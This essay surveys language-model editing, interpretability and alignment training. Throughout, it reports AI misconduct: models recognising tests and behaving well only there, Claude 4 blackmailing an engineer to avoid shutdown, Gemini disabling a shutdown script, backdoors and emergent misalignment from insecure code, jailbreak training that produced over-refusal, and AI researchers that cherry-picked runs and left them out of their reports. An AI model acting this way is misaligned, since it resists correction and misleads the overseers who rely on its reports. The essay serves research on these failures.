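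Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the main results and then kept editing. Performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. By then the editing had also weakened the model's general abilities and its refusal of unsafe requests, neither of which anyone had tried to change. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven on newer model families, partly because its code assumes a particular arrangement of layers. *HiEdit* (2026), which describes 20,000 successive edits to Llama 3, likewise reports that models edited with existing methods start to lose old knowledge after about 5,000 edits.

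Newer methods do less damage. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) describes a method that made 10,000 successive edits to a Llama model and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 62% to 58%. Other methods had lowered it to 10% within the first few thousand edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. Thousands of edits therefore need not wreck a model, but these results don't show whether it can reason from its new facts.

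Interference would be a smaller problem if keys hardly overlapped. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had large language models write the weights of small question-answering systems directly, without training. Free to choose the design, the language models chose tables in which each row holds one fact. In one such table, a typical key used about seven of 3,368 concepts, so the keys of two facts seldom overlapped much. Removing one written line from models built on such tables changed, on average, between 0.5 and 1.8 answers out of 3,530 test questions. When a language model wrote facts into a transformer, whose keys are dense and overlap, edits stayed local less reliably.

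The tables are easy to edit but not very capable. The best one got 54.4% of the four-option science questions right, while an ordinary pretrained model with under a billion parameters reached 82.1% after fine-tuning. The sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained to be readable were also less capable than ordinary ones.

### Keeping facts outside the network

Another way to avoid interference is to leave the shared weights unchanged and store new facts elsewhere. *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code* (Kim, November 2026) describes a model that does this. It combines a trained network of 103 million parameters with almost 8 gigabytes of tables of statistics on which words tend to follow which. Edits go into a separate layer of records, each containing a subject's name, a key and an answer. A record takes effect only if the exact name appears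 in the last 64 tokens and the model's current activations closely match the key. The layer then makes the stored answer the model's most likely next token.

After 10,000 successive edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly and 97.4% of rephrased ones, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. With fine-tuning, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the edits, and its perplexity rose above 1,000, meaning it could barely predict ordinary text. Kim had also found that writing the facts into the model's own tables failed. The model looks up entries in these tables using the last few words before the answer, which are almost always the same standard question wording, whatever the subject.

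One could object that this adds records to the model without changing what it has learned. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) doesn't count looking facts up in an external database as editing parameters. This objection hardly matters to an owner who only wants the right answer. The paper also argues that added memory modules scale poorly because outdated entries pile up. Kim deals with part of this problem by letting a new record replace an old one about the same subject and relation.

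A revised fact is harder to apply when the question doesn't mention its subject. A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince", so a stored fact about Prince can't take effect unless the model writes his name first. Models that reason step by step may do so. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores revised facts in a separate memory that the model consults as it reads and writes. The edited models answered questions needing up to four steps better than models using rival methods, because each written step could call up the next revised fact. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also reports good results on multi-step questions after the researchers replaced facts in an external store without retraining the model.

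Some developers keep facts outside the network from the start by training models to look them up instead of memorising them. An earlier version of this approach could store only facts that fitted the pattern of subject, relation and object, such as "Prince, sibling, Tyka Nelson". *Co-LMLM* (2026) stores free-form text instead, which can hold knowledge that doesn't fit the pattern. Keeping facts outside the network makes them easier to find and correct, but much of what people want to change in a model, such as how it reasons or what it refuses to do, isn't a list of facts.

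### Which other facts should change?

An external store can also record how facts depend on each other. In *TANSAR* (2026), each new fact joins a network of links governed by explicit rules, and the editor can undo a change exactly, including its effects on the links. *ChainEdit* (2025) also uses logical rules to carry an edit through to related facts. But someone has to choose the rules, and more access to the model doesn't determine what they should be.

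Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, and even their own examples conflict. In one, Prince should keep his mother after an edit makes Carminowe his brother. Yet one of their rules gives a person the mother of any sibling, so Prince should get Carminowe's mother. The edit doesn't determine whether the two men share Prince's mother, share Carminowe's, or are half-brothers with the same father. Logically, the model's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, and there is usually more than one way to make them so.

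In another example, Cohen and colleagues move Rome from Italy to France and expect this to change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. The Colosseum clearly has to move with the city, but the language is less certain, because borders can change without people changing how they talk. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

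Which other facts should change can also depend on the reason for the edit. Suppose an owner changes Messi's club in the model from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. If Messi has just transferred, the model should keep the fact that he used to play in Paris. If the model was wrong and he never played there, the edit should also remove his Paris years and any goals the model credits him with there. The requested edit is the same in both cases, and reading every weight in the model would not reveal which one the owner meant.

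## Finding and adjusting concepts inside a model

Editing a fact starts from a sentence such as "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", but there is no such sentence to correct when someone wants a chatbot to flatter its users less. To make changes like this, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to concepts, and strengthen or weaken them while the model runs.

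### Three concepts in two neurons

A language model works with far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so each concept can't have its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mix of neurons, and these directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent dogs, France and anger. The three directions can point away from one another at equal angles:

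- dogs = (1, 0)
- France = (−0.5, 0.866)
- anger = (−0.5, −0.866)

A text about dogs gives the activations (1, 0). Later layers can measure each concept by multiplying the activations by its direction and adding the products, which gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative results to zero leaves only dogs. The same method works for France and anger, so two neurons can hold three concepts. But looking at the first neuron alone would be confusing, because its activation changes with all three.

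Concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. A text about dogs in France gives (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866), which measures as 0.5 for each concept, half of what it should be. If anger is also present, the three directions add up to (0, 0) and the layer keeps no trace of any of them. Superposition therefore works well only if few of the concepts that share neurons are present at once.

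A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. It turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, one for each candidate feature. Then it multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. Gradient descent trains it to make the copy accurate while keeping most of the numbers at zero. People or another AI then name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

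The zeros matter because different combinations of features can produce the same activations. In the two-neuron layer, (2, 0) equals 2 × dogs, but it also equals 3 × dogs + France + anger. Training favours the first description because it uses one feature instead of three. This preference for fewer features can also lead to a wrong answer. The activations (0.5, 0.866) could be dogs plus France, or a single fourth feature that points in that direction. If dogs and France often occur together, training can favour the single feature, even though the layer has no such concept.

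In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

The copies may also be worse than they sound. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's copy usually made the model only as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

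### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering uses a simple sum:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A negative strength weakens the concept.

A text about France gives the two-neuron layer activations of (−0.5, 0.866). Steering towards dogs at a strength of 1 changes them to (0.5, 0.866), which raises the measurement for dogs to 0.5 but lowers the one for France from 1 to 0.5. At a strength of 2, the activations are (1.5, 0.866), and the measurements are 1.5 for dogs and zero for France. The unintended drop in France happens because its direction overlaps with the one for dogs.

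In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's Claude models. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Researchers can also find a direction without an autoencoder, by running the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant concept and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, describes a case where this was very useful. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's misbehaviour score unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. An Anthropic team found a direction for this recognition from a single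 pair of prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

The team did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. But steering can have side effects, as the France example shows, so it's hard to be sure that all of the 8% was behaviour the model had been suppressing.

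### Bible verses and decimal numbers

To repair the error about 9.9 and 9.11 mentioned near the start, Transluce began with neurons rather than features from an autoencoder. Llama 3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward networks. An AI wrote a short description of each, based on the texts that activated it most strongly. Transluce built a tool that lists the neurons with the most influence on a particular answer and groups them by topic. For the wrong answer, the groups included neurons for dates and Bible verses, and the researchers corrected the answer by suppressing them.

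People often confuse labelling a part of a model with predicting what a change to it will do, or with knowing everything it does. Transluce had labels for the neurons, which suggested a change, and in this case the change had the expected effect. The researchers did not need to know everything the neurons did, and we can't learn that from the repair.

Correcting the model's answer by suppressing its neurons for Bible verses doesn't explain why those neurons became active in a question about arithmetic. The model may have treated 9.11 as a verse. Or the neurons may respond to any pair of numbers separated by a point, and Bible verses were just the most common case in the texts used to label them. In that case, suppressing them might also disturb the model's answers about software, where version 9.11 is newer than version 9.9. The repair also doesn't show how the model compares decimals when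 it gets them right.

The labels also aren't enough to decide when to use the repair, because a user who asks which of two verses comes first may need the neurons that someone else wants to suppress.

### How well steering works

*Evaluating feature steering*, a 2024 Anthropic paper by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, measured the off-target effects of adjusting 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate adjustments could change the model's answers without much harm to its general abilities, but stronger ones reduced those abilities, sometimes until the model was useless. Strengthening a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias, but features of this sort could also have a large effect on age bias. The researchers concluded that the texts in which a feature is active don't always predict its effects. More encouragingly,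 adjusting a neutrality feature reduced all nine kinds of bias they measured, with little damage to the abilities they tested.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the grades, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent answer about the concept that ignored the question would score zero.

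Prompting, or asking the model to include the concept, averaged about 0.9. The best form of fine-tuning averaged about 0.7, a new method that learned a direction from labelled examples about 0.5, and features from sparse autoencoders less than 0.2. For most everyday purposes, a sentence in the prompt therefore adjusts a model better than a feature does. Prompting was also the better method for the invented facts that Cohen and colleagues tested.

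Prompting also has limits. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to behave as if it weren't being tested would probably have confirmed that it was.

Later work suggests that some of the failures came from choosing features by the wrong criterion. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether adjusting it will steer the model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose single neurons partly by what they add to a model's output. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

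### Steering a model while it trains

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Given only a trait's name and a short description, a language model wrote instructions that encouraged the trait, instructions that discouraged it, and questions that would bring it out. The researchers ran a model with each set of instructions and averaged the activations separately for answers that showed the trait and answers that didn't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

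The vectors helped predict the effects of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on various sets of flawed examples, some containing only wrong answers to maths questions or bad medical advice. When training moved a model's activations further along a persona vector, the model later showed more of the corresponding trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

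Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait, but it could also lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better. A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the trait is evil, the model starts at 0 along the evil direction, and the flawed training examples are what a model at 4 would most naturally write. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they move the model to 4. If the developers add the 4 themselves, changing the weights in that way no longer reduces the error, so gradient descent doesn't do it. When training ends and the developers stop adding the 4, the model goes back to about 0.

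This method combines the two kinds of access in the white-box debate. Gradient descent still determines every change to the weights, but researchers use something they have read from the activations to prevent a change they don't want. They can get a vector for a trait without understanding how the model produces it, but only if they think of the trait beforehand and the model shows it when told to.

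### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations using weights learned from labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data.

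In a December 2025 post, the team announced a general change of direction. It gave up the goal of explaining whole networks in the way that earlier work led by Neel Nanda, who heads the team, had explained how a small network adds numbers by rotation. The post says that autoencoders' errors show "no signs of going away" and that when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts make up for it. It also says that modern models are much more complicated to explain because they work through long chains of reasoning and use tools. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model internally distinguishes people it can recall facts about from people it can't.

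Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a practical task and trying the easiest method first. In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers explained and corrected this without needing to examine the model's weights or activations. They read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, though its behaviour had looked like an attempt to preserve itself. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

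Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's, by working backwards from their uses. The team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep working on ambitious explanations, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. The team changed course based on a judgment about how best to use researchers' time, which doesn't show that a full explanation is impossible.

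Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into readable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explained that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so the method that worked on Gemini may catch less in future. Another reason is that AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to anticipate the effects of alignment training, which Lindsey says often generalises poorly.

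*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes a model's activations in plain English. One copy of a language model learns to describe a set of activations, and another learns to rebuild the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

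### Were the neurons readable all along?

As these teams turned to practical work, researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argued that the original goal was closer than most people thought. Nick Cammarata had helped establish the idea that networks jumble unrelated concepts together, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he called that idea a mistake.

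Some early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to have almost no readable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design and weak research tools. After retraining the network with ordinary design improvements, but no extra neurons or training images, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. Smaller versions of the network didn't mix unrelated things together either, but they had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

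Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to have several meanings began with one meaning that later broadened. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its uses were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one ignores and on what counts as a single job.

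Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers reported three main results:

- When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.
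- An AI judge that had read a description of a neuron could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that an AI had guessed from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

The first result means that someone explaining one prediction can ignore most of the neurons. It doesn't mean that 92% of them are useless, because each token strongly activates a different set.

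A model may still need a great many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, single-network models.

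The critics also noted that Goodfire had left one part of its model untouched, an expert that is active for every token. When they included it, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. They have not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure. Individual neurons could still be easy to interpret, but the critics' results suggest that a complete explanation of each prediction must cover more neurons in larger models.

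The 95% accuracy is also less useful than it sounds for predicting when a neuron will be active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and a judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is strongly active. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't. Fewer than one in fifty of its choices would be right. The third result is stronger evidence because it tests whether a description captures enough of the neuron's activity to replace it.

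Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but pointed out that people mainly want explanations for situations they haven't seen before. The critic proposed testing the descriptions on nonsense, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to get round its safety training. The critic also suggested judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

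### What a label can leave out

A label based on what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1-8B, the model that Transluce repaired. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name, and someone who looked only at those texts would see no connection between passwords and the Bible.

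Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the model's output, and their results support part of Goodfire's case. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally stand for related ideas, so people can read how the model recalls the fact, but can't control that recall through any single neuron.

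The difference matters most when someone wants to be sure that knowledge has been removed from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models did worse on questions about it, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A developer could label the neurons involved, correctly predict that the model would stop answering, and still be wrong to think the knowledge had been removed.

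## Changing a model's values and skills by training

Training is the best evidence for the white-box argument. Every capable language model got its abilities from training, although its developers didn't need to know what any weight did, much as breeders made chickens larger without reading their DNA.

Training needs a stand-in for what the developers want. In supervised fine-tuning, the stand-in is a set of example answers, and training reduces the model's error in predicting them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer who wants an honest model can write honest examples or reward answers that a grader rates as honest, but gradient descent uses only the examples and the grades.

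### Two rules with the same training score

Suppose a tiny model has to decide whether to endorse a claim. Its first input, *t*, is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. Its second, *u*, is 1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if the user rejects it. The model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and endorses the claim if the rating is positive:

rating = *a* × *t* + *b* × *u*

The developers want a rating of 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. But their training examples include only true claims that users believe and false claims that users reject, so *t* and *u* are always equal. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore get a perfect score, including those that make the model follow the truth (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and those that make it flatter the user (*a* = 0, *b* = 1).

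Because the two inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at zero, they both end at 0.5. But suppose earlier training has left the model with a habit of agreeing, so that *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.6. Their sum is 0.4 short of 1, so gradient descent adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.2 and 0.8. The training error is now zero, but the habit of agreeing is stronger than before. When a user believes something false, the rating is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and the model endorses it.

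One more example would fix this. If the developers add a false claim that a user believes, with a target of −1, then −*a* + *b* must equal −1 while *a* + *b* still equals 1, so *a* must be 1 and *b* must be 0. The developers can add this example without knowing either weight but, as with the fan's dimmers, they have to think of it.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Training examples can also fit a much broader rule than the one developers meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model said that AIs should enslave humans and gave people dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while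 the original model never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

The flawed code alone didn't cause the change. When the researchers altered the examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class, a model fine-tuned on them gave no such answers. One plausible explanation is that the original examples fitted two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user without telling them", and training strengthened both. The persona vectors described earlier are one way to detect such a shift in the activations.

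In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. Someone who had every weight of this model but didn't know the phrase could test it at length without finding anything wrong.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

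If training on bad examples can affect behavior beyond their subject, training on good ones might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated which kinds of training would make Anthropic's Claude models behave better in situations the training didn't cover.

The research started from a known failure of Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In this test, Claude handles a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Two similar tests gave the model an opportunity to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

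The researchers think this happened because the models' earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, without the tools that let a model act by itself. In a situation unlike that training, the model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and do what AIs do in the fiction it was trained on. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The tiny model's habit of agreeing persisted for a similar reason, since none of its training examples went against that habit.

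The researchers generated scenarios with temptations similar to those in the tests and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI resisted in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to explain its reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much text.

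The model improved on the tests but not on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Training on advice worked better. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude helps the user think it through. The AI itself is never tempted and has no tools. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the audits. Much of the effect depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

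Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that did not demonstrate what to say to a user. It included documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behaved well, with some stories about handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In an experiment on a model at an earlier stage of training, a large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, though one of the researchers' main worries had been that it would not.

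A model could learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. The researchers found some evidence against this, because the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail less. But the trained models gave somewhat different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods, did this.

These experiments support the optimists in one important respect, because the researchers changed how models behaved in unfamiliar situations without working out what any weight did. But they relied on ideas about what a model might infer from different kinds of text, and they tested many sets of examples to find the ones that worked. They admit they don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning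 to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

These results are compatible with Lindsey's later warning that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues described the best of many attempts, mostly on smaller or older models, and their first attempt failed in the way Lindsey describes.

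### Claude searches for better training

Kutasov and colleagues needed a lot of trial and error to find good training examples, and an AI might find them faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner described a system in which Claude searched for the examples. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

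For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, write the code and train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the scores on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

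The scoring rule made it hard to win by improving on only one benchmark. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these results. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0, which is zero. A method that closes 30% of the gap on each of the three benchmarks gets an overall score of 30%.

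One of Claude's methods for reducing deception resembles the extra example that corrected the tiny model. A small model may know that the capital of Australia is Canberra, yet accept a document's claim that it is Sydney. Training the model to ignore what the document claims could also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. Claude therefore wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement, which the model should accept, and the other a false one, which it should correct. The model could learn to respond correctly to both only by attending to whether the statement was true.

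The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. In every case, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the failure in simulated conversations with an AI playing a difficult user.

Anthropic's summary of the work reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison is unfair to the humans. According to the full paper, the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down each idea but could not test and revise it, whereas Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Claude's search was cheap, though, at about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 for each researcher.

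Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training examples but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set, which had about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after all of Anthropic's alignment training.

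As a side effect, all ten selected methods lowered the small models' scores for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The researchers' check for lost abilities used only 200 test prompts for this skill, so it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. By November the paper had a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

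### What a better score shows about values

When a model does better on a benchmark it wasn't trained on, developers have good reason to expect it to behave better in similar cases. How similar the cases must be depends on what the training taught. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only meant to read. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

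A model can also get a better safety score by refusing more requests. In another experiment, agents tried to improve a model's resistance to jailbreaks on one benchmark. The methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. Some of the rejected models in these experiments answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, too few to be useful.

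Even with several benchmarks, the method with the highest score didn't always produce the best behaviour. For deception, Chen and colleagues tested four methods from different parts of the leaderboard in simulated conversations, which an AI judge rated from 1 (safest) to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The last two scores are too close to tell apart, so the winner may have been no safer than the method from the middle. With so few methods tested, this could also be chance.

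Rare failures are hard to rule out, however good the benchmark is. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time in a certain kind of situation. It would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests, so a perfect result is only fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If users put the model in such situations ten million times, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 failures. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations users create and that the model can't distinguish the two.

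Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the last assumption matters. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. As described earlier, it also misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. Training on similar scenarios may have made the tests easier for it to recognise, though these results don't prove it.

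Later models with broader training have caused more serious trouble. After investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Developers can keep adding tests, but each one covers a failure that somebody has already seen or imagined.

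We can be fairly confident that training changes what models do, sometimes in situations very different from the training examples. It is much harder to tell whether a model has adopted a value, because a model that refuses blackmail on principle can get the same test score as one that refuses it only in familiar settings.

### Asking AIs to invent a training method

Skills are usually easier to score than values, because a test can check whether a program runs or an answer is correct. So one might expect an AI with a model's weights, the training code and plenty of computing power to find better ways to train. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested this.

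In the test, two AIs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way to improve an already trained model. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI training, and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

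On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol also seemed to have copied its method from earlier work. Fable 5's method achieved about 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both AIs claimed more than this. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. Some runs score well by chance. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and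 Sol left them out of its own.

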